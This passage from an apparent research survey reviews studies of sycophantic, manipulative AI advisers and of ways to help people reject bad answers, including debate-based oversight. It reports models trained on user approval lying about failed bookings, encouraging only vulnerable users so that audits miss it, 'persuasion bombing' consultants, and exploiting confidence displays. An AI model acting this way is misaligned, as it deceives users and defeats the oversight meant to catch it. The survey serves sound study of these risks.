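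Developers can also train chatbots on ratings from users, such as a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation. These ratings are free and plentiful, but users are rating answers to their own questions, often about their own plans or beliefs. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that training on ratings from the person who asked the question makes a chatbot more sycophantic, because raters favour what they already believe.

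In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on approval from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users gave bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users talked about temptations such as drug use and gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. Micah Carroll, who co-led this work, is also one of Wen's critics.

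The researchers then changed this second setting so that only 2% of users, described as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded encouragement. The rest preferred sound advice. Encouraging everyone would have displeased 98% of users, so the chatbot could earn the most approval by telling the two groups apart. It learned to encourage the vulnerable users and give the others sound advice. The researchers got similar results without telling the model that the 2% were gullible.

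Targeting makes the problem hard to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, an auditor who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none of theirs. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no difference between the original model and the one that had learned to target these users.

Fixes had mixed results. Adding safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot replaced lies about the booking with a subtler tactic. It tried to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

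These experiments used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to reward bad behaviour. The results show what a model can learn if some users rate this way, but not how many real users do.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, released on 25 April 2025, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

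The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the company changed several things at once, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's checks before the release also failed. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' positive reaction. Users' approval had also helped to train the model, so it was unlikely to reveal a problem that training on approval had caused. OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release.

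### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that flattery affects people's judgement. They first tested 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of these posts.

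The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those who got the endorsement rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to repair the relationship. In the other two, participants imagined a conflict and wrote to the other person. Half of those who had read an endorsement apologized or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read criticism.

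People nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to return for similar advice. When participants thought the advice came from an AI instead of a person, they trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

These experiments had no neutral adviser, so some of the difference may have arisen because criticism made people more contrite. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. The experiments also measured whether people intended to return, not whether they did.

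Flattering replies received more approval immediately, unlike the reliance-building messages in Oberman's model, so even an oracle that gives little weight to later rewards would have a reason to send them.

A sycophantic oracle can weaken the veto without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a woman who has half decided to cut off her brother asks for advice, and the oracle tells her she is right to do it. She could reject this answer, but it gives her no reason to, and she may become too sure of herself to ask anyone else.

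### When training rewards accuracy

Rating-based training doesn't have to favour persuasion over truth. Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether their answers were correct. The models then gave more correct answers, and people's approval of wrong ones rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. On the reading questions, the models' explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. Developers can use this reward when they can check the answer, as with a program that has a full set of tests, but it is harder to use for advice about a career or a marriage.

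Developers can reward admissions of uncertainty too. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a model scores best by always guessing. Taking off a point for each wrong answer, like the payment rule in the film experiments, would make "I don't know" score better than a guess that is probably wrong. Raters who prefer confident answers would undo this, and so would rewarding immediate satisfaction, as the shopping assistant's training did.

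Another option is to subtract points when a chatbot agrees with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from making this more common. In the simplified example above, it equals the difference between the score for agreeing with the user and the score for correcting them. They haven't tested the penalty in practice. It also requires a reliable way to detect when a chatbot agrees with a false belief, and a chatbot could learn to agree in ways that the detector misses, much as the booking assistant found an alternative to lying.

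Some recent models resist arguing for falsehoods. GPT-5.2 did so in the conspiracy experiments, but those experiments don't show which part of its training was responsible.

### By-product or goal?

Developers can train a model to persuade by rewarding it for how far it changes people's beliefs. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that training on this reward alone, which did not depend on whether the model was honest, substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. When the researchers also guided the model's choice of strategies, started from a stronger model and rewarded good conduct, the resulting models were both better behaved and more persuasive.

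Persuasion appears to be a by-product of ordinary training. In separate studies, Wen, Liang and Williams trained models that misled people because doing so earned higher scores. None of the three studies shows a model trying to spread a belief for reasons of its own. Williams and colleagues did find written reasoning in which their model planned to manipulate users, usually with the stated aim of benefiting them. But this is weak evidence that the model had such a plan, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer.

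If persuasiveness is a by-product of ordinary training, it should be strongest where raters can't check an answer or already want to believe it. An oracle with its own aims could be persuasive on any subject that served those aims. But models with only ordinary training can also persuade on request, as the chatbots in the bookselling experiment did without special training in persuasion.

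## What happens outside the laboratory

In everyday life, people choose what to ask chatbots, and sometimes they ask the AI to decide for them. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured how often people do this with personal questions that have no agreed right answer, such as whether to quit a job. They say someone uses an AI "as an oracle" when they ask it for a verdict rather than for help reaching one. This definition is narrower than the one used in AI safety.

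### How often people ask for a verdict

The researchers sorted personal questions into four tasks, each of which a person can hand over to the AI or keep.

| Task | Asking for a verdict | Asking for help |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Does her message mean she is upset? | What else could her message mean? |
| Judging right and wrong | Was my manager unfair to me? | What would make the criticism fair or unfair? |
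| Choosing what to do | What should I do this evening? | What are my options for this evening? |
| Expressing oneself | Write to her and say I can't come | Make my draft sound warmer |

An AI model did the sorting. Two human experts each agreed with it on just under three-quarters of a test sample. Many individual labels are therefore debatable, but large differences between groups should be real.

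In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, about 11,000 messages fitted the table, out of 1.8 million English conversations. In ThoughtTrace, a 2026 collection of 8,526 messages from 1,058 people, 38% did. The shares differ so much because the collections attracted different users, and neither gives a reliable rate for the public. The way people phrased such questions differed less between the collections. People asked for a verdict more than 90% of the time when they wanted to understand or judge something, but only about 45% of the time when they were choosing what to do.

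The researchers followed individuals over several years by asking 52 Americans to donate their chat histories, which held 140,834 messages. Within each person's history, the odds that a personal question was a request for a verdict rose by about 40% a year. Someone who began by requesting a verdict in half of their personal questions would do so in 58% of them a year later. These people also sent twice as many messages each year, so their requests for verdicts more than doubled. However, the requests stayed roughly level as a share of all messages, partly because people asked the AI to write fewer personal messages for them. WildChat showed no overall rise either.

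Only 12 of the 52 donors correctly named their most frequent kind of request. After seeing how often the AI had told them what to think or do, one wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" Twenty-three said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said they used it about the right amount. Nineteen planned to ask for fewer verdicts. The donors may not be typical, since only 139 of the 932 people who started the survey used AI enough, and in the right way, to qualify.

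Cheng and colleagues also tested whether people ask an AI for verdicts more often than they ask a person. They had 520 people discuss a real decision with a partner labelled either as an AI or as another participant. Every partner was an AI model, but those labelled as participants were told to act human.

| Share of participants' messages that asked for | Partner labelled AI | Partner labelled human |
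|---|---|---|
| Any verdict, whole conversation | 20.0% | 11.1% |
| A decision, whole conversation | 13.9% | 8.1% |
| Any verdict, second message only | 16.9% | 7.9% |

The second message gives the fairest comparison, because participants wrote their first before they met their partner and had seen only one reply when they wrote their second. That reply could still differ depending on whether the AI was acting as itself or as a person, so the label may not explain the whole gap. But the result fits Tomaino's finding that people argue less with a partner they believe to be an AI.

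The AI's manner made a smaller difference. In a three-week trial with 1,015 people, participants asked for a verdict in 4.4% of their messages to a balanced chatbot and about 5.5% of their messages to one that flattered or contradicted them.

None of these figures shows what people did with the answers. Someone who asks whether to leave a partner may just want to find out how a "yes" feels. People use coin tosses in the same way, and if the result disappoints them, they realize they wanted the other option.

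### Consultants who challenged the model

At work, people are often supposed to question an AI's answer before they use it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees questioned GPT-4's answers while using it to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Researchers from MIT, Harvard and the University of Warwick logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the model's replies.

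When the consultants asked for justification, GPT-4 first produced more statistics and analysis to support its original answer. When they pressed further, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be more transparent, but kept its recommendation. If they still weren't satisfied, it used a wider mix of tactics, including claims about its own credibility, restated arguments and friendly talk of what "we" could achieve. It sometimes admitted an error but treated it as minor, or blamed the consultant for not supplying the data. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". According to the publisher's summary of their MIT Sloan Management Review article, *Validating LLM Output?*, so much unrequested data could overwhelm people and lead them to override their own expert judgement.

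GPT-4 flattered the consultants but kept disagreeing with them, whereas a purely sycophantic chatbot would have given in. Flattery combined with disagreement is harder to deal with, because someone who has just received an apology and a new table of figures may feel that their objection has been answered.

There is nothing wrong with defending a correct answer, though the education writer Stephen Downes doubts that this task had one. According to Walsh, the model also defended wrong recommendations. If it argues equally hard whether it is right or wrong, consultants can't use its persistence to judge whether to give in. Walsh doesn't report how many did give in, so the study is better evidence that the model tried to persuade consultants than that it succeeded. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to push harder or more gently.

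In another experiment at the same firm, with more than 750 consultants, those who used GPT-4 on a business problem got it wrong 23% more often than those without it, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Working Limitations of Large Language Models*. The article attributes this to both the model's frequent errors and the persuasive reasons it gave for them.

Walsh gives no date for the persuasion study. It probably took place in 2023, because Downes identifies the model as that year's GPT-4, and Axios' *How AI can put mistakes into overdrive* (2023) reported in September on a GPT-4 experiment with 758 of the firm's consultants. Accounts of the persuasion study's size differ. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, counts 244 consultants, perhaps including those who never challenged the model. Walsh mentions no tests of newer models, which may respond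 to doubt quite differently.

### Conversations with Claude

The consultants had a professional reason to check what the model told them, but people who ask a chatbot about their private lives often don't challenge it at all. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found this in *Who's in Charge?*, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. An AI model rated the conversations and summarized the patterns so that the researchers didn't have to read anyone's private messages.

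Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Deferring to an AI isn't disempowering by itself. Someone who asks Claude to draft a letter to the council about a local forest isn't disempowered if the letter expresses her views, but she is if she sends one that argues for a position she doesn't hold.

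A transcript rarely reveals what a person's values are, so the researchers mainly rated the potential for disempowerment, meaning how far a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. For beliefs, a mild case might be one where Claude let a small factual error stand, and a severe one where it confirmed a delusion. For actions, a mild case might be a user asking whether to send a message now, and a severe one a user handing over decisions in many parts of life. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs some of the researchers, published these rates:

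| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would fall in the top right-hand cell. Between 8% and 10% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

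The rates of severe cases are less certain than they look. The AI's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but an error of one level could still turn a moderate case into a severe one. If the AI mistakenly rated one in ten moderate belief cases as severe, those mistakes would make up about half of the belief cases it rated severe.

Claude misled people more often by agreeing with what they already believed than by inventing facts, which it seldom did. For example, it told users who thought they were under surveillance that the evidence was "CONFIRMED". In other conversations it declared a user's partner "toxic", or wrote users' romantic messages in full and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Users asked for these things and rarely objected. They could have rejected the advice at any point but saw no reason to. Anthropic concludes that people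 gave up their judgement voluntarily and that Claude went along with this rather than overriding them.

### How users rated these conversations

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This was true for all three kinds of distortion.

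Ratings fell below average when a conversation contained signs that the user's actions or values had been distorted. For example, some users sent a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and wrote things like "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their own intuition. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, because they thought the belief was true.

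A developer who trained a chatbot directly on these ratings would therefore risk encouraging all three kinds. Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model would also encourage them, using one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On 360 invented prompts that invited bad answers, choosing the replies that this model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were.

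The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. The researchers can't say why. Claude may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss their troubles with it. Better models may also have given people fewer ordinary failures to report, which would make the troubling conversations a larger share of those rated.

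### What the transcripts leave out

In the main sample, about 1 conversation in 2,100 showed signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and about 1 in 5,600 showed signs of a distorted action. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets sending a message has little reason to tell the chatbot. They found no sign of distorted value judgements in that sample, but a person whose values had shifted might not notice for years.

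The analysis also looked at each conversation separately. A woman who asked Claude about her marriage every night for six months would appear as about 180 unrelated conversations, each perhaps mild. The reliance that grows over many rounds in Oberman's model would mostly not show up in data like these.

The transcripts also don't show what people would have done without Claude. Someone who left her husband after Claude called him abusive might have left anyway, and Claude might have been right about him. Most of what Claude knew about the husband came from her, so neither Claude nor the researchers could check whether he was abusive.

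### When the alternative to the advice gets worse

A professional who rejects an oracle's advice usually falls back on her own skill, which may fade if she uses the oracle every day.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a Polish study published in 2025, looked for this in colonoscopy, where doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres and counted only examinations done without AI. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth, with a margin of uncertainty from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

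If the AI caused the fall, a doctor at one of these centres who distrusted it and switched it off would have judged less well than she did before it was introduced. But the study only compared the periods before and after. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first, and the season or some other trend could have affected the results. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose so much skill, although they might quickly get into the habit of looking less carefully.

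The closest study to a replication found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a rough substitute for counting adenomas.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
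|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. As a group, their results stayed somewhat better afterwards than at the start, but only because the ones with low detection rates did few of the later examinations. After allowing for differences between doctors, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group.

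The Norwegian study doesn't refute the Polish result, because its figures for experienced doctors are still compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The two studies also tested different situations. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI and knew that nothing would catch what they missed. In Poland the AI had entered routine use, so doctors may have switched between examinations with and without it, which could make it harder to stay alert.

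AI may even help beginners build skills. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better working independently than doctors who had trained without it. However, the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

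### When people overrule good advice

The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing measurable from the AI even while it was running. They may have dismissed flags that were correct, or the AI may have flagged only polyps they would have spotted anyway. The trial counted polyps but not flags, so we can't tell which happened.

Some of Claude's most dependent users still rejected some of its advice. Sharma and colleagues describe people who consulted Claude about nearly everything and followed it on small daily choices, such as whether to shower or eat first, but avoided therapists and relatives even when Claude recommended them. That advice was probably good, and following it might have made them less dependent.

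Hospital doctors dismiss many of the warnings that prescribing software gives them about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations of drugs. They are often right to, because the warning doesn't apply to the patient or repeats something the doctor has already considered. But a doctor who dismisses dozens of useless warnings may also dismiss an important one.

A high rate of dismissal doesn't show which of these is happening. Suppose two doctors each get 100 warnings, of which 10 should change the prescription, and each dismisses 90.

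| | Useless warnings dismissed (of 90) | Important warnings dismissed (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 85 | 5 |
| Second doctor | 81 | 9 |

The first doctor's d′ is about 1.6, slightly better than the original reviewer's in the worked example near the start. The second doctor's is zero, because she dismisses nine warnings in ten whether they matter or not. Even the first doctor misses half of the important warnings. A hospital would need to check what happened to the patients whose warnings were dismissed to know which kind of doctor it had.

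## Tests of measures that help people reject bad answers

Telling people to be careful does little good. Showing the word "Verify" on the screen made no measurable difference to Skitka's students, and doctors who dismiss nine in ten warnings probably already know that some of them matter. Researchers have therefore tried changing what people see or must do before they decide. For some questions, mostly in mathematics, a computer can check the answer instead.

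### Explanations

If an AI gives its reasons, a person can look for flaws in them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people do this. Its 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were favourable, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI did about as well as people (84% right on the reviews), so copying it was not an obviously good strategy. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence level. Some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this highlighted the words that seemed to have influenced the AI most.

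On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. People who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. But on the book reviews, explanations helped people somewhat when the AI was wrong, perhaps because people could easily see most of its mistakes.

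The researchers also tried having the AI point out the evidence for its second choice. In a pilot study, this made people less inclined to follow its mistakes, but they also gained less when it was right. In the main study, people did no better overall with an AI that pointed out evidence for its second choice only when it was unsure than with one that just showed its confidence. Explanations written by a person didn't significantly help either.

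Unlike highlighted words, a language model can answer objections. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease. In some sessions, the participant then questioned a single AI adviser, GPT-4o, which cited sources and argued for a verdict that was wrong about half the time. People who started with the right answer kept it in only 49% of sessions when the adviser argued against it, while those who started with the wrong answer switched in 75% of sessions when the adviser was right.

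Across all sessions with a single adviser, people's ability to tell its right verdicts from its wrong ones hardly changed. Their d′, which measures this ability, was about 0.58 for their first answers and about 0.67 after the conversation. They mostly became more willing to agree. The same thing happened in Schoenegger and colleagues' quiz. In Teng and colleagues' trial, medical students who read correct explanations did no better than those who read none.

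### Making people think first

People may accept explanations because checking each one is hard work. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed a remedy from medicine, the cognitive forcing function, which interrupts a quick decision and makes someone think. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI named the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals.

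Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer before they saw it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. These three versions had similar effects, so the table combines them.

| | No AI | AI's suggestion shown immediately | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
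| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse with the AI than without it. Accuracy over all the meals barely changed, so forced reflection must also have made people miss some right answers. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 67% if they had to reflect. At those rates, forced reflection improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that was wrong 5% of the time, it would lower accuracy by nearly four percentage points. These figures are rough, because the small differences behind them could be due to chance. If they are about right, forced reflection seems best kept for decisions where following a bad answer does far more harm than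 missing a good one.

Participants found the forced versions more complex. Participants who liked and trusted their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose a design by its users' ratings might choose the one that helped them least in rejecting wrong answers.

Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by their scores on the "need for cognition" scale, which predicted resistance to persuasion in Jones and colleagues' experiments. When the AI was wrong, forced reflection raised the share of high scorers who correctly identified both the ingredient and its replacement from 2% to 11%. Among low scorers, the share rose from 3% to about 6%, which could be due to chance. On the easier task of finding the ingredient, both groups improved by similar amounts.

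Later experiments give less reason to rely on answering first. Pesapane and colleagues' radiologists followed wrong advice almost as often when they had made their own assessment beforehand. All of Rahman's and Jones's participants committed to an answer before they talked to the AI, and many still abandoned a correct one. Answering first gives people something to compare with the advice, but an AI that can argue can try to persuade them that their answer is wrong.

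Researchers have also begun to apply forced reflection to longer pieces of work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares different ways of making people reflect on the plans an AI follows when it helps them write. It looks at over-reliance, trust and how critically people feel they are thinking. The last is a poor substitute for measuring errors, because people who accept wrong answers often feel sure of them.

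### Confidence displays and warnings

An AI can help people choose which answers to check by showing how confident it is in each one. In each of Bansal's sets of 50 reviews, the AI got one wrong among the 25 it was most confident about and seven wrong among the other 25. Without reading any reviews, someone could reject every answer in the less confident half. This would catch seven of the eight mistakes but also reject 18 of the 42 right answers, for a d′ of about 1.3. They would still have to judge those 25 reviews themselves.

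However, the confidence figures have to be accurate. The original model's figures were a poor guide to how often it was right, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct them using examples with known answers. Showing people a confidence figure can also fail to change what they do. In the meal experiment, one group saw a notice such as "The AI is 60% confident in its suggestion" whenever the AI was unsure, and did no better than people who saw only the explanation.

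Training can make confidence figures less reliable. After training for user satisfaction, Liang's shopping assistant stopped telling users when it lacked information. An oracle with its own aims would have strong reason to express high confidence in the few answers that would most advance those aims if people accepted them, so someone who checked only its low-confidence answers would not check those few.

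A general warning gives people even less information, because it applies equally to good and bad answers. Jones and colleagues warned participants that their adviser might be wrong, but many who got no feedback still followed an adviser that had always been wrong. Even labels on individual books had little effect in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop.

### Two AIs that argue with each other

A person who can't find the flaw in an argument may recognize it when someone else points it out. This is the idea behind debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Two AIs defend different answers to a question and attack each other's arguments, and a human judge picks the winner. Irving and colleagues assumed that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If so, developers could also train AIs to win debates, and the AIs would learn to tell the truth because they would lose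 when they lied.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) first tested this with human debaters, mostly students on New York University's debate team. The debaters had read a science-fiction story. The judge hadn't read it and had to choose between two answers to a difficult question about it. Each debater defended one answer and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. In the comparison group, the judge questioned a single "consultant", who defended the wrong answer half the time.

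The judges' scores depended on how sure they were as well as on which answer they favoured:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the right answer, and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who was 80% sure of the right answer after two extra rounds scored −0.42, while one who was 80% sure of the wrong answer scored −2.42. Judges therefore did best by stating their real confidence and stopping when they would learn little from another round.

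Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after questioning a consultant, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultations. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate had no advantage.

AI debaters did better in a trial published a few months later. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges answered similar questions correctly 88% of the time after AI debates, 78% after questioning one AI and 60% with no help. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges and added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic. The judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser on every task when the adviser was assigned a side at random.

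More recent trials have used questions about the real world, on which judges already have opinions. Rahman's participants judged some of the COVID-19 claims after a debate between two copies of GPT-4o. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate but fell slightly with a single adviser. Among people with mainstream views, someone went from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions with debate and 22.9% of sessions with one adviser.

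The newest trial is Carro, Mester and colleagues' *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which analysed 507 human judgements. The questions covered little-known developments in science and technology, such as "mirror life", and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. After a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With one adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

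Guessing could explain some of the rise in accuracy after debate. Each question had two possible answers, so debates that only confused people into guessing would still have raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50%. Combining several judges' answers helped more. When the researchers counted the answers as votes and gave confident ones more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not raise accuracy further.

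| Trial | Who argued | Judges right after one adviser | Judges right after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Debate leads by nine or ten points each time. But in all four trials the single adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time, which no company would accept in a product. Rahman's participants were right in about 84% of sessions when their adviser was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they responded the same way to an adviser that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time, more often than they were with debate. Debate would do better only if the single adviser was right less than about 70% of the time.

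People may have reason to keep using debate even after an oracle has built up a good record. An oracle with aims of its own could be right on every question except the one that mattered to it, and an opponent might expose that wrong answer. But if people use debate for everything, it will also lead them to some wrong answers on ordinary questions, because one of the AIs is always arguing for something false.

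### When persuasiveness helps the truth

When a single adviser becomes more persuasive, its wrong answers do more damage. In a debate, the opponent becomes more persuasive too, and most of the extra persuasion cancels out. If the truth is easier to argue for, the rest helps the debater who is defending it.

In an invented example, a judge would choose the right answer 60% of the time unaided. An adviser of strength s, arguing alone, shifts the log-odds of the judge's choice toward its answer by s if that answer is false and by 1.2s if it is true, because a true answer has more real evidence to cite. In a debate between two equally strong advisers, the shifts oppose each other, leaving a net shift of 0.2s toward the truth. The last column assumes instead that the truth is harder to argue for, so arguing for it shifts the judge by only 0.8s.

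| Strength (s) | One adviser, wrong half the time | Debate, truth easier to argue | Debate, truth harder to argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 59% | 65% | 55% |
| 3 | 53% | 73% | 45% |

Khan and colleagues made their AIs more persuasive by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most likely to convince the judge. This made AI judges more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser.

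The judges' mistakes in Michael and colleagues' trial suggest why. When judges questioned one human consultant, about half of their mistakes occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence, and a more skilful consultant would obscure it better. Nearly half of the mistakes in human debates occurred because the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation, which a more skilful debater would do less often.

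### Where debate fails

The outcome in the last column of the table is a real possibility on some subjects, because a true answer may be complicated and a false one simple, or a judge may respond to how an argument sounds. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested the second problem in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), with 369 people who read debates about who had committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments in a style meant to exploit a weakness in human judgement. This moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

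The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so an ordinary debate might have less effect. Also, only one side used the manipulative style, whereas two AIs trained to win would presumably both learn it. The effects might then cancel out, but the judge would have to choose between two manipulative arguments and would do well only if the truth still had some advantage.

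Debate also needs a right answer for one side to defend. Every trial gave the judge two answers, one of them correct. Someone who asks an oracle how to save a failing business may hear a debate between two bad plans, and the winning plan will seem better because it survived criticism. If both debaters are copies of one model, they may have learned the same falsehood, and neither will challenge it. The debaters also have to know more than the judge. According to Carro and colleagues, earlier studies found that when the debaters had no extra information, debate gave no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

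Reading debates takes time, so developers may want to have a weaker AI judge them. Carro's results are a reason for caution. Although debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, most of the other models showed no significant gain, and one small model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

An alternative that takes fewer resources is to have one AI raise objections. This avoids two problems with human devil's advocates: they often argue weakly for things they don't believe, and their colleagues may come to dislike them. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) mentions an earlier experiment in which an AI devil's advocate improved groups' predictions of risk under the right conditions. Adding more advisers is riskier, because people may feel pressure to conform when the advisers all agree. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) weighs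 that pressure against the gain in accuracy from adding them. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, people gave up right answers most often when the AIs agreed on a wrong one.

### Answers that a machine can check

If an oracle says that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying, even though finding the two factors may take some work. The result of the check doesn't depend on the oracle's honesty or on how well it argues.

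A formal proof can help people reject a bad argument for a theorem. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, generally by computer. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks each proof and rejects it if any step breaks the rules, so persuasive writing has no effect on the result.

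On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. He had written it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it after four checks:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Experts had already vetted this statement, which belongs to Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library.
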